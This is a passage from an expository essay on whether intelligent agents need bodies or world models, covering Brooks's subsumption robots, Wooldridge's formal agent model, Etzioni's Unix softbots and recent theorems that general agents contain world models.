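4. Use the force sensors to lift the legs over obstacles.
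5. Use the inclinometer to switch off the adjustment for rough ground when it would not help.
6. Use the whiskers to lift the feet over obstacles.
7. Walk only when the infrared sensors detect a person.
8. Follow the person, by changing how far particular legs swing back.

Genghis had no central record of its position and posture, or even a separate record for each leg. A conventional controller would keep a central record and break each command from a planner into instructions for individual legs. In Genghis, different parts of the network controlled the separate motors of a single leg. Each motor had its own small controller, which passed on messages from several places without combining them. Brooks says his group added every layer without changing the existing network.

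Genghis walked successfully over rough terrain. Brooks wrote that "we believe" its robustness came from the distributed control. This was a reasonable guess, but he only asked the reader to imagine the alternative controller, and nobody had tested it on the same legs over the same terrain.

Genghis's designers had worked out its leg coordination by hand. Pattie Maes and Brooks later programmed an early six-legged robot to learn it. Each leg had its own behaviours, which monitored the other behaviours, and a switch on the robot's belly sent negative feedback when the robot fell down. After about 20 trials per leg, over a minute or two, the flailing legs settled into an alternating tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing forward. The robot learned when to use its behaviours, but the programmers still supplied the behaviours themselves. In 1991 Brooks said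 that his laboratory had not yet got a robot to learn an entirely new behaviour, and that an attempt using simulated evolution had failed.

### Toto

Brooks had written in 1986 that making maps was crucial for useful robots, yet subsumption seemed unable to support them. The original language had no data structures, and a running program could not create new modules. Maja Matarić worked around these limits with Toto, a robot with twelve sonars and a compass.

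Toto's lower layers made it wander and follow walls. Another layer detected landmarks of only a few types, such as walls, corridors and clutter. Each landmark was a record that a detector had fired while the robot was passing, and not quite an object in the world, as Brooks explains in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*. These records were good enough for a map because the detectors averaged noisy sonar readings over time and gave consistent results at any given place, even if the robot approached it along a somewhat different path.

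Matarić gave Toto a supply of identical small networks to serve as the nodes of its map. When Toto detected a new landmark, an unused node assigned itself to that landmark and linked itself to the nodes for neighbouring ones. From then on, the node compared new detections with expectations set by its neighbouring nodes, and became more active if the robot seemed to be at its landmark.

Toto also used the nodes to find routes. Suppose it is in a corridor, and someone presses the button on the robot that sends it to a certain wall. The node for that wall becomes excited, and the excitement spreads through the links, along with an estimate of the distance covered so far. It reaches the corridor's node by two routes, one of 9 metres and one of 14. The corridor's node gives the direction of the shorter route, and the robot sets off. At the next landmark, a different node is active and gives the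 next direction. No part of the program contains the whole route. If Toto has two goals at once, it heads for the nearer one.

Matarić first got this working with a few types of behaviour and then added more. A network that generated expectations from recent landmarks let the robot recover after getting lost. A rough estimate of position, based on compass readings over time, helped it distinguish between places that gave similar sonar readings. Brooks concluded that a system with no central map-maker could still build a globally consistent map. Toto shows this, at least for indoor spaces with a handful of landmark types, and it refutes the common idea that subsumption robots could only react to what was in front of them. There is a separate dispute about whether its nodes amount to a world model.

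### Missing comparisons

Allen crossed a busy room, Herbert fetched an object from a desk and Genghis walked over rough ground. None of them had a central model, so they showed that a machine can do these tasks without one. It is harder to say whether subsumption was better than the older design, because nobody had tested the two on the same robot.

Brooks said that Allen performed better than Moravec's Stanford Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation, "even allowing for the different sensing modalities". But he did not measure the effect of the different sensors, which could be large. Sonar measures distance directly, while the Cart spent much of its time computing distances from photographs. The Cart also ran on a computer from the 1970s. Allen's speed could have come from its architecture, its sonars, its newer computer or all three. A fair test would have given the Cart's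 planner a ring of sonars.

Brooks acknowledged that it was sometimes hard to compare his group's success with that of traditional researchers, because the two were tackling human abilities in a different order. Shakey could plan to push a particular box through a particular door, but none of Brooks's robots took instructions of that kind. Matarić's additions to Toto came closest to a controlled experiment, because the same robot ran with fewer behaviours and then with more. They are good evidence that layers can be added one at a time, but they don't show how this architecture compares with others.

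### Whether the design could scale

In 1986 Brooks set out eight levels of competence that a mobile robot should reach, numbered from 0 to 7:

| Level | What the robot can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Avoid contact with objects |
| 1 | Wander without hitting things |
| 2 | Explore by heading for distant places |
| 3 | Build a map and plan routes |
| 4 | Notice changes in the static environment |
| 5 | Reason about identifiable objects and perform tasks with them |
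| 6 | Make and carry out plans that change the world |
| 7 | Reason about how objects behave and adjust its plans |

When Brooks published the list, Allen had reached level 1 and part of level 2. Toto later reached level 3. Herbert performed a level 5 task, but without reasoning about cans. By 1991, Brooks's robots had not reached levels 6 and 7, which cover much of what traditional AI researchers meant by intelligence.

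Brooks had some reason for optimism. His robots had worked from the start in offices full of people, so he did not expect the sudden difficulties that come with leaving a simplified laboratory. They had also gone from a handful of sensors on the first robots to more than 150 on Attila, the successor to Genghis. He conceded that the interactions between layers became more complex as layers were added. In response, his group developed ways to switch whole sets of behaviours on and off, including one modelled on lobster hormones, which he said had given them "breathing room".

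Brooks admitted that he did not know how well his approach would scale. He had no proof that it could, even in principle, do everything one might want of it. He also had no way to predict how behaviours would conflict when combined, so a designer had to find the conflicts by running the robot. Fifteen behaviours make 105 pairs that might interfere, and a hundred make 4,950. In 1990, when Brooks listed the problems his approach had to solve soon, the first was how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together.

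## Wooldridge and Etzioni: an agent needs an environment, not a body

By the early 1990s "agent" had become a fashionable word in computing, and most of the agents people discussed had no body. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, both computer scientists in Britain, describe in *Intelligent agents* (1995) how the word spread from AI into networking and user interface design. They repeat Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed researchers on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed AI researchers. They wanted a definition that would cover both a mobile robot and a mail program.

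### The definition

In the 1999 textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. He deliberately leaves the kind of environment open. One of his examples is xbiff, a small Unix program that senses and acts only through software. It monitors a user's incoming mail and changes an icon on the screen when there are unread messages.

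The word "situated" excludes MYCIN, the medical program that Brooks had also criticised. A doctor typed in the facts and read the advice, so MYCIN did not examine or treat patients itself. Wooldridge calls such programs "inherently disembodied", meaning that they have no direct contact with any environment. The term is confusing because Brooks would call that a lack of situatedness. The mail program is not "disembodied" in Wooldridge's sense, even though it has no body in Brooks's sense.

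The word "autonomously" excludes the objects of object-oriented programming. An object is a part of a program that holds its own data and carries out certain operations on it. It controls the data but not its own behaviour, because any other object can trigger its public operations at any time. Wooldridge contrasts this with an agent, which decides whether to comply with a request.

The phrase about objectives excludes few programs, because nearly every program has a purpose. *Intelligent Agents* (Payne, 2013), a set of University of Liverpool course slides that draws on Wooldridge's work, uses "delegated objectives" instead, which is better suited to a program that works for somebody other than its designer.

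### The formal model

Wooldridge also stated the definition mathematically. The symbols below are from the later version, in Payne's slides, and the example is a thermostat in a room.

- *E* is the set of states the environment can be in. Here there are two, cold and OK.
- *Ac* is the set of actions the agent can take: on and off.
- A run, *r*, is a sequence of alternating states and actions, such as cold, on, cold, on, OK.
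- *τ* (tau) is the state transformer, which describes how the environment behaves. It takes a run that ends in an action and returns the set of states that could come next.
- *Ag* is the agent. It takes a run that ends in a state and returns an action.

In symbols, `τ : R^Ac → 2^E` and `Ag : R^E → Ac`. `R^Ac` is the set of runs that end in an action, `R^E` is the set of runs that end in a state, and `2^E` is the set of all subsets of *E*. An environment consists of *E*, a starting state *e₀* and *τ*.

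Suppose the room starts cold and the thermostat switches the heater on. *τ* returns {cold, OK}, because the room may stay cold if someone has left the door open. One of those states then occurs, and the agent chooses again. The environment would be deterministic if *τ* always returned a set with one member. The run ends when *τ* returns the empty set.

*τ* takes the whole run as input because an early action can affect what happens much later. If the heater burns oil and its tank holds enough for a hundred uses, "on" can lead to cold or OK on the first cold morning, but only to cold once the tank is empty, even though the state and action are the same. In his 1999 chapter, Wooldridge used a simpler function that takes only the current state and action. It could not represent this difference unless the modeller added the oil level to the state. The choice between the two functions is mostly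 a matter of convenience.

So far *Ag* is only a rule that links histories to actions. To get closer to a program that someone could write, Wooldridge divides the agent into three functions:

- `see : E → Per` turns the state of the environment into a percept. *Per* is the set of possible percepts.
- `next : I × Per → I` combines the agent's current internal state with the new percept to produce a new internal state. *I* is the set of internal states.
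- `action : I → Ac` chooses an action from the internal state.

The agent runs these in order, performs the action and starts again. A basic thermostat doesn't need `next`, because it responds only to the present temperature. Wooldridge calls this kind of agent purely reactive. A better thermostat might use `next` to track how long the heater has run without warming the room, and switch it off after an hour, assuming that a window is open.

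Nothing in the model is specifically physical. *E* could be the states of a room or of a file system. For a robot in a room, *E* would also have to include the robot's position and battery charge, so the model treats much of the robot's body as part of its environment. The model also leaves out how long anything takes, which is a problem for anyone using it to design a simulator.

Two agents are behaviourally equivalent in an environment if they produce the same set of possible runs there. An observer could not tell them apart, even if one were a planner with a detailed world model and the other a stack of simple behaviours like Brooks's.

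### What the thermostat can't distinguish

Wooldridge illustrates `see` with a thermostat and two facts: whether the room temperature is OK, and whether John Major is Prime Minister. Together they give four possible states of the environment.

| State | Temperature OK? | Major Prime Minister? | Percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s₁* | No | No | too cold |
| *s₂* | No | Yes | too cold |
| *s₃* | Yes | No | OK |
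| *s₄* | Yes | Yes | OK |

The thermostat has only two percepts, so it can't tell *s₁* from *s₂*, or *s₃* from *s₄*. In general, `see` groups together the states of an environment that the agent can't tell apart. An agent with a different percept for every state would have perfect perception, and one with the same percept for every state would have none.

A thermostat can't detect who the British Prime Minister is, but this is harmless because the Prime Minister has no effect on the heating. A lamp under the thermostat can cause a problem, because a cold room with the lamp can produce the same percept as a warm room without it. The heater should be on in the first case and off in the second, and no rule that uses only the current percept can get both right. The thermostat needs to have another sensor or use its memory.

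Brooks made much the same point about robots when he borrowed the term Merkwelt. Wooldridge's version also applies to a program that can list a file's name but has no permission to open it.

### Easy and hard environments

To describe what makes an agent's job difficult, Wooldridge borrows five scales from the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

| Easy end | Hard end | Extra work at the hard end |
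|---|---|---|
| Accessible: the agent can get complete, accurate and current information | Inaccessible | Act on partial information, or spend actions on finding out more |
| Deterministic: each action has one guaranteed effect | Non-deterministic | Check whether an action worked, and recover if it failed |
| Static: only the agent changes anything | Dynamic | Allow for changes while deciding and acting |
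| Discrete: there is a fixed, finite number of actions and percepts | Continuous | Deal with situations that nobody could list in advance |
| Episodic: each task is independent of the others | Non-episodic | Consider how a choice now affects later ones |

Chess is discrete, for instance, and driving a taxi is continuous. Sorting mail is episodic, because a mistake with one letter doesn't affect the next. The everyday physical world is at the hard end of all five scales.

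Software environments can be nearly as hard for an agent as the physical world. Wooldridge lists both the Internet and the physical world as inaccessible environments. The Internet is also dynamic, since other people and programs keep changing it. Even if computers are deterministic, that is little help once an environment is complex enough, a point Wooldridge repeats from Russell and Norvig. A program requesting a web page, for example, can't predict that a distant server is about to crash.

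The clearest difference is on the fourth scale. Commands and their output are strings of characters, while a robot's wheel can slip by any amount. If Brooks is right that a body matters, these scales capture only part of the reason, because they describe how hard an environment is, not what it is made of.

### Reactive, proactive and social

In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings required any agent to have four properties: autonomy, reactivity, proactiveness and social ability. By 1999 Wooldridge required only autonomous action of an agent, and required the other three properties only of an *intelligent* agent. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent under the later definition, but not as an intelligent one.

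A reactive agent notices changes in its environment and responds soon enough to be useful. A proactive agent takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Wooldridge points out that each is easy to build alone. Any ordinary procedure pursues a goal, as long as nothing changes while it runs, and a list of rules is enough for reacting. Combining them is difficult, and he compares the two ways of failing to two kinds of bad manager. One stays with a project long after it has become pointless, and the other switches projects so often that none gets finished.

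Payne illustrates the problem using Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear at random. When the agent is halfway to one, that hole may vanish or a much closer one may open up.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should stop to reconsider. As Wooldridge reports, they compared "bold" agents, which never reconsidered, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered constantly, and varied how fast the world changed. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they dropped hopeless goals and took new opportunities. The experiment, which did not require a robot, is evidence that the right design for an agent depends on its environment.

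Wooldridge thinks social ability requires more than exchanging data, which computers do routinely. Other agents have their own goals, so an agent may have to negotiate or pay to get their help. Payne gives the example of two housemates with one television who agree to watch football tonight and a film tomorrow.

Brooks's robots pass only part of this test. They were certainly reactive, but none of them negotiated with anyone. Herbert's search for soda cans looks proactive, although a critic could call it a set of reactions.

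### Wooldridge's version of Brooks's architecture

Wooldridge shared two complaints that Brooks had made about the older robot design. He thought that building agents literally as theorem provers, which work out each action by logical deduction, would be almost entirely impractical. Such an agent might prove that an action was the best available when it started thinking, but the world could have changed by the time it finished. He also regarded the problem of turning a camera image into logical statements as essentially unsolved.

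Wooldridge presents subsumption as one of four ways to build an agent, and reduces it to an ordered list of rules. Each rule pairs a set of percepts with an action. When several rules apply, the agent follows the one with the highest priority. The time needed to choose an action grows at most with the square of the number of rules or percepts, whichever is larger, and a hardware version could choose within nanoseconds.

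His main example is a problem that Luc Steels devised. Several vehicles must collect rock samples on a distant planet. The samples lie in clusters at unknown places, and hills block radio messages between vehicles. The mothership sends out a signal that weakens with distance, so a vehicle can get home by moving towards a stronger signal. Vehicles also carry radioactive crumbs that they can drop and detect. The rules, from highest priority to lowest, are:

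1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
2. If carrying samples at the mothership, drop them.
3. If carrying samples elsewhere, drop two crumbs and head for the mothership.
4. If there is a sample, pick it up.
5. If there are crumbs, pick up one and head away from the mothership.
6. Otherwise, move at random.

A vehicle that finds rocks leaves a trail of crumbs on its way home, and other vehicles follow the trail out, each removing some crumbs as it goes. Once the rocks run out, no vehicle lays new crumbs and the trail soon disappears. Steels found that this method came close to the best possible performance in many situations. He tested it in simulation, so one of the best demonstrations of Brooks's approach to building robots used no physical robots.

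Wooldridge then lists five problems with purely reactive agents. They need enough information in their immediate surroundings to choose an action, they take a short-term view, and it is difficult to see how they could learn. Their behaviour emerges from interactions that the designer doesn't fully understand, so building one takes laborious trial and error. Designs with more than about ten layers also become too complex to follow.

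Some of these problems are partly due to Wooldridge's simplification, which he acknowledges. His rules have no memory, but Brooks's modules had timers and registers. Wooldridge also lets lower layers override higher ones, whereas Brooks let higher layers take over from lower ones. Toto's map is a fair answer to the first two problems, and the six-legged robot that learned to walk is a partial answer to the third. Brooks wrote in 1991 that recent work in his style had demonstrated representations, plans, goals and learning. He had largely conceded the last two problems.

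### Etzioni's softbots

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, answered Brooks directly in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). He accepts for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argues that robots are still "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research.

Robots are unnecessary because an operating system or a database is already a real environment. Nobody builds it for the experiment, and other people keep using it while the agent works. Robots are also insufficient because researchers can spend all their effort on perception and movement and never get to planning or reasoning. Etzioni proposed the softbot, or software robot, as a complement to mobile robots.

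Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, describe a softbot they had built, named Rodney. Its effectors were Unix commands that change something, such as `mv`, which moves or renames a file. Its sensors were commands that report something, such as `ls`, which lists the files in a directory. A user could tell Rodney to display any new bulletin-board message containing the word "bicycle", or to compress all large files at midnight if nobody had changed them for a week.

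Unlike Brooks's robots, Rodney had a world model and a planner in the STRIPS tradition. But Rodney couldn't rely on its model being complete, as a blocks-world program could. No program has the name of every file on every machine it can reach, and the information it does have soon goes out of date as people log out or delete things. Etzioni and colleagues therefore allowed each statement in the model to be true, false or unknown. They also distinguished commands that change the world from those that only return information about it.

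Distinguishing between finding out a fact and making it true prevents a serious mistake. Suppose a user asks Rodney to find the file called `core-dump` and delete it. A planner whose only goal is to make "there is a file named core-dump" true could rename the user's paper, `paper.tex`, to `core-dump` and then delete it. Etzioni and colleagues added a type of goal, `find-out`, that requires the planner to discover a fact without altering it. The problem doesn't arise in a simple blocks world, where the planner starts with a complete description and has nothing to find out.

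Rodney also mixed planning with action. It could run `ls` halfway through planning and use the result to decide what to do next. If a command failed, it went back to its last choice and tried something else. The original planning method was mathematically guaranteed to find a correct plan if one existed, but Etzioni and colleagues admit that acting in the middle of planning "plays havoc" with that guarantee.

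*UW computer scientists work to make computers smarter*, in University of Washington Magazine, describes a demonstration in which Rodney looked for a man's telephone number. Rodney searched a bibliographic database, found that the man had published papers at the University of Maryland, located his e-mail address and used it to get the number. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) extended the same approach to file transfers, e-mail and the search services of the early Internet.

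Etzioni's argument that softbots are cheaper and easier to experiment with than robots is hard to dispute. Another laboratory can copy a softbot and repeat the experiment, whereas a robot like Herbert was hard even to keep running. With a real operating system, researchers also don't have to guess how the environment will behave, as they do when they simulate a room.

Etzioni had less evidence that softbots would advance the study of intelligence. He and his colleagues listed eight capabilities that a softbot should have, including learning, natural language and cooperation with other agents, and said that their own softbot had only a small subset of them. Coen (1994), in *Software agents are a testbed for other realms in Core AI*, agreed with Etzioni's conclusion but rejected his arguments for it. He also noted that softbots seemed to interact only with their owners, so they lacked what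 Wooldridge called social ability.

Etzioni recounts in *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup* that the project led to a company, Netbot, which the Internet firm Excite bought in 1997. Payne quotes him as saying that the company made its agents "dumber and dumber and dumber" until they made money. Commercial success of this kind shows that situated software is useful, but it is weak evidence that softbots are a route to intelligence.

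### What Brooks could answer

Etzioni calls the problems that software environments avoid "peripheral". Brooks could object to that word, because he considers those problems, which include noisy sensors and the representation of shapes, to be most of the work. He argued that choosing a description of the world is harder than reasoning with that description. Unix gave the softbot Rodney a ready-made description in which every file has a name, an owner and a size, so Rodney never had to work out where one file ended and the next began. Its programmers had also written models of more than forty commands by hand, so they had already decided what each command's output meant.

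Etzioni has a decent reply. When a blocks-world researcher wrote down the contents of a room, the list left out nearly everything about the room. The output of `ls` is incomplete too, but it gives the actual names of the files, and the softbot Rodney could use those names to move or delete them. Rodney really was dealing with its environment, and it could do real damage there. But Etzioni can't show from this that success in Unix would carry over to a kitchen, where objects don't come with names.

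Brooks could also point out that Etzioni's thesis is about where to do research. Someone could accept that softbots are a cheap and productive way to study planning and still believe that full intelligence needs a body. Etzioni later said that Brooks had proposed robots as the "sole" basis for AI research. That description fits the physical grounding hypothesis, but Brooks also expected several approaches to continue.

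Finally, Brooks could reject the softbot because all its knowledge comes from text. This objection would be weak on its own because it assumes the physical grounding hypothesis, which is the point in dispute. He would have to support it with his argument about meaning.

### What the weaker definition gives up

Dropping the body leaves out properties that matter a great deal for a robot. Bekey (1998) notes in *On autonomous robots* that robots have physical dimensions and can exert force on other things. A softbot can't physically collide with anyone, but it can copy itself to another machine and start running there, which no robot of the period could do.

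The weaker definition also lets in almost everything. In an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings concede that even a transistor could count as an agent if the only test were autonomous, rational action. They considered admitting only "high-level" systems that reason with symbols, but this would have excluded thermostats and also Brooks's robots, which they thought too impressive to leave out.

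They settled on a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, under which an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description has to mention beliefs and desires. One can describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that supplies current whenever it believes someone wants it. The description is consistent but adds nothing, because everyone knows how a switch works. The drawback of the test is that whether a machine counts as an agent depends partly on how much the observer knows about it.

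Brooks's stricter requirement doesn't solve this problem, since a thermostat nearly meets it too. Neither definition was meant to separate intelligent systems from simple ones. Wooldridge used reactivity, proactiveness and social ability to make that distinction, and Brooks used the range of things a robot could do.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as an environment. In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings allowed an agent's environment to be "a user via a graphical user interface". If a user can be an environment, then MYCIN had one after all, because it acted by asking the doctor questions and sensed the answers. Wooldridge can exclude MYCIN only by treating the patient as the environment that matters.

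GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* (2026) recounts how Etzioni, tired of carrying out ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions in one browser window after another, asked it which of them was working for the other. At that point ChatGPT was situated in the conversation but not in his computer, because it could affect his files only through him, much as MYCIN could affect a patient only through a doctor.

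## Can an agent act well without an internal model of the world?

Etzioni's softbot planned with a world model and most of Brooks's robots did not, yet both were in continual contact with their environments. Whether an agent needs a model is therefore a separate question from whether it needs a body. The answer to the first question depends heavily on what counts as a model, and Brooks's view of representation was less extreme than the title *Intelligence without Representation* suggests.

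### What Brooks denied

In that paper, Brooks called representation "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building most of an intelligent system. He never defined the word, as Jordanous points out, so readers must infer his meaning from what he rejected. He rejected a central store of knowledge that the whole system consults, and explicit goals that some process inside the robot selects from. He also rejected models that have one symbol for each object and track that object over time.

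In 1991 Brooks said that a robot could have "partial models of the world", and he called the criticism that he opposed all internal representations "invalid". The robot Allen had a very small model of this kind, a running total of its wheel counts that it used to work out how far it still had to go. The robot Toto had a larger one, a map, which Brooks could accept because no central planner read it.

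Brooks claimed that complete models of the environment are both impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. Most of his opponents would have accepted that complete models are impossible, but they disputed how much a robot could do with reflexes and a few partial models. Brooks thought it could do most of what people do, because people spend most of the day on routine activity rather than problem-solving.

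### Kirsh's objection

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He summed up Brooks's challenge as the claim that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts.

Kirsh preferred to argue about concepts because the word "representation" was too vague. The wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that vary with things in the room, and if that is enough for representation, Brooks was already using representations. To have the concept *red*, an agent must also be able to apply it to different things, such as apples and paint, and to consider whether something it has never seen might be red. Brooks's robot Allen could use sonar readings to move away from a wall, but could not combine them into a thought about some other wall.

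Kirsh conceded a good deal to Brooks, using a jigsaw puzzle as his example. A player can usually tell whether a piece fits by looking at the piece and the gap, and can try it if in doubt. A correct placement never ruins a later one, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. Kirsh calls the puzzle perceptually hard but intellectually simple. Similarly, a robot might recognise every door in a building from two opposite corners of the frame, and would need a general idea of a door only if somebody installed an unusual one.

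This works only if the present scene contains enough cues to pick out an action that will not do irreversible damage later. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that often fail this condition:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one may have to predict
- responding to things beyond the range of the senses, such as a future danger
- taking an objective view of a situation, for example to follow a new recipe or somebody's advice
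- solving problems, such as how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit in a new pot
- creative activity, including much of language and music

An agent making tea for guests might well manage the pouring and stirring with Brooks's methods. But the number of cups depends on people in another room, and the best way to stack the tray depends on the route to the parlour, and the agent can't see the people or the route from the kettle.

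Some items on the list are more convincing than others. Steels's rock-collecting vehicles cooperated by following trails of crumbs, without predicting one another, so the presence of other agents does not by itself require concepts. Kirsh's case is much stronger where mistakes are permanent. A robot can try another arrangement if a stack of cups wobbles on the kitchen table, but not if the stack falls on the stairs and the cups break.

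Kirsh also answered the complaint that reasoning with concepts is too slow for real life. A person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds. Nobody knew how people did this, but concepts were surely involved, so using them could not be inherently slow.

Brooks took up Kirsh's title in a 1997 paper, *From Earwigs to Humans*. He acknowledged that robots built his way had mostly imitated the locomotion and navigation of insects and had rarely handled objects. He argued that extending the work to human-level intelligence would still lead to something very different from traditional AI, and his group was by then building a humanoid robot called Cog. The paper was more a research plan than a rebuttal, since Brooks accepted the gap Kirsh had described and did not show how a robot would lay the tea tray.

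### Whether situated systems are symbolic after all

Brooks had attacked Herbert Simon's symbol system hypothesis. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that the systems proposed as alternatives to symbolic AI were themselves "thoroughly symbolic". They defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that stands for something, such as an object, a sensation or a movement. A symbol need not resemble a word, and nobody has to be conscious of it.

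Vera and Simon give the example of a driver on a curving road. Elaborate processing has to turn the light on the driver's retina into an internal state that stands for "road curves left", and that state triggers another that stands for "turn left", even though the driver seems to follow the road without any thought. Vera and Simon call both states symbols, and they cite Brooks's robots as good examples of systems that work this way. They also accept that any internal model of a real scene will be highly incomplete.

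Pengi, Agre and Chapman's game-playing program, is the hardest case for them. Its designers held that everyday life is "a continual improvisation". Spector's *Situated Activity* quotes their description of the game, in which a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and either side can kick a block to make it slide. Because Pengi represents only the bee that is chasing it now, a rule such as "if a block lies between me and the bee chasing me, kick the block" works for every bee. Brooks answered the charge of symbolism by arguing that such a representation gets its meaning from the agent's interaction with the world and does not need a fixed match between a symbol and an object.

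That difference in design does not make Pengi non-symbolic. The word "I" also refers to a different thing depending on who uses it, but it is still a symbol. The difference matters when an agent has to know which individual it is dealing with. If one bee were much faster than the rest, Pengi would do better to remember which one, but "the bee chasing me" could not store that information.

In *Situated Action*, a reply to Vera and Simon, Clancey (1993) argued that they had wrongly treated structures in the brain as the same kind of thing as the symbols people write down and read. This is a fair warning about brains, but it has less force against a claim about Pengi, because anyone can inspect the program. By this stage the two sides largely agreed on what the robots did but still disagreed on what to call it.

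### A theorem about general agents

More than thirty years later, in *General agents need world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and Abel of Google DeepMind asked the question without defining "symbol". They define a world model by the information in it, whatever its form. The model is a table that gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state, correct to within some error. They prove that if an agent is capable enough, an experimenter can work out this table from the agent's choices alone.

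The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent perceives the complete state, and its choices involve no randomness.
- The agent accepts goals. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
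- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent. A perfect agent has a failure rate *δ* of 0, and one with a *δ* of 0.9 may be only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best.

Suppose a robot stands at a door with a worn button. A press opens the door 7 times in 10, and the door then closes by itself. If the robot's goal is to have the door open at the next step, it should press the button. It should do so even if the button worked only once in a hundred presses, because waiting never opens the door. A reflex is therefore enough, and somebody watching the robot can't tell from its choice how reliable the button is.

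Now the experimenter offers the robot a choice of two longer goals. It can sound its horn and press the button ten times, and it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. Or it can flash its lamp and press the button ten times, and it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. The horn and the lamp only commit the robot to one of the goals.

When *r* is 2, the robot should flash its lamp, since the door will almost certainly open more than twice. When *r* is 9, it should sound the horn. A perfect robot switches from lamp to horn as *r* goes from 6 to 7, because the chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent and the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent. The experimenter can calculate from this change alone that the button works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With a hundred presses instead of ten, the range narrows to about one percentage point. The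 experimenter never has to press the button or look inside the robot, and can repeat the procedure for every action in every state.

Richens and his co-authors prove that the error in each estimated probability is no larger than this:

`|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )`

*P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate. If *P* is 0.7 for the button, the estimate from a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 11 is off by at most about 0.2. At depth 101, the limit falls to about 0.065. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the same two limits apply at depths 101 and 1,001. Even an unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because a small error can be much larger than the probability being estimated. If the door jams once in ten thousand presses, an error of 0.01 is a hundred times the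 true probability, so an imperfect agent's model may contain nothing useful about jams.

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no guarantee, which could have been just a weakness in the proof. The DeepMind team therefore proved a second theorem about agents whose goals concern only the next step. They constructed an agent that makes the best choice for every such goal, whatever the value of a given probability. Because the agent behaves the same way for every value, no method could recover the probability from its behaviour. Brooks was therefore right that agents of this kind need no world model.

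The team also tried the procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agent failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This result is encouraging, but an office has far more than 20 states.

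### What the theorem leaves open

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a version of the paper with a fourth author, replaces "need" in the title with "contain", which is closer to what they proved. Information about the world is somewhere in the agent's policy (its complete set of choices), but the agent may not use it to plan. The information could be spread across hundreds of simple behaviours with no central store, which Brooks would have accepted. Richens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and present this as an answer to Brooks.

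The theorem answers Brooks only for agents that can take on many different goals. Herbert only collected cans, so the theorem does not apply to it. Among the robots Allen, Herbert, Genghis and Toto, only Toto let people choose its destination, and it was also the only one with a map.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives an exact figure for how much an agent has to know to maximise a single ordinary reward. Someone who knows nothing about the environment gains *n* log *m* bits of information about it by learning the best policy, where *n* is here the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, or less than six bytes. The full table of probabilities would take far more. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an informal explanation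 of the result, adds that the goals in the DeepMind proof are unusual, since they involve attempting the same transition repeatedly, and that many goals don't require full information about the world.

The theorem also assumes that the agent perceives everything, which is a strong assumption for robots. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption and allowed the agent to act at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. He showed that choices between two sequences of sub-goals are enough to recover the model from an agent that does not randomise.

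Cifuentes points out that the extension, oddly, holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The robot at the door could be blind, wander at random until it happened to press the button ten times, and succeed without ever finding out. It would still have to choose correctly between horn and lamp at the start, and that choice reveals what it knows about the button. The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the real state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, Cifuentes notes, even a perfect agent may not need to know the true probabilities. The result may therefore not apply to Brooks's robots, because their behaviours responded to sensor readings. Herbert's hand, for example, closed when something broke a beam, whether or not it was a can.

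In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state alone will fail more often than that on some goal. This does not refute the original theorem, which also covers agents that remember their history, but it suggests that few real agents would meet the theorem's conditions.

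Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. An agent that shops on the web has to know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can be completely wrong about pages it never visits. If it does well on goals that isolate one such step, they can guarantee that its behaviour implies an accurate estimate for that step. But their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge but can't discover an unknown fact about the world. A model that is accurate only where the agent's tasks require it is close to the partial models that Brooks allowed.

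### How much of the slogan survives

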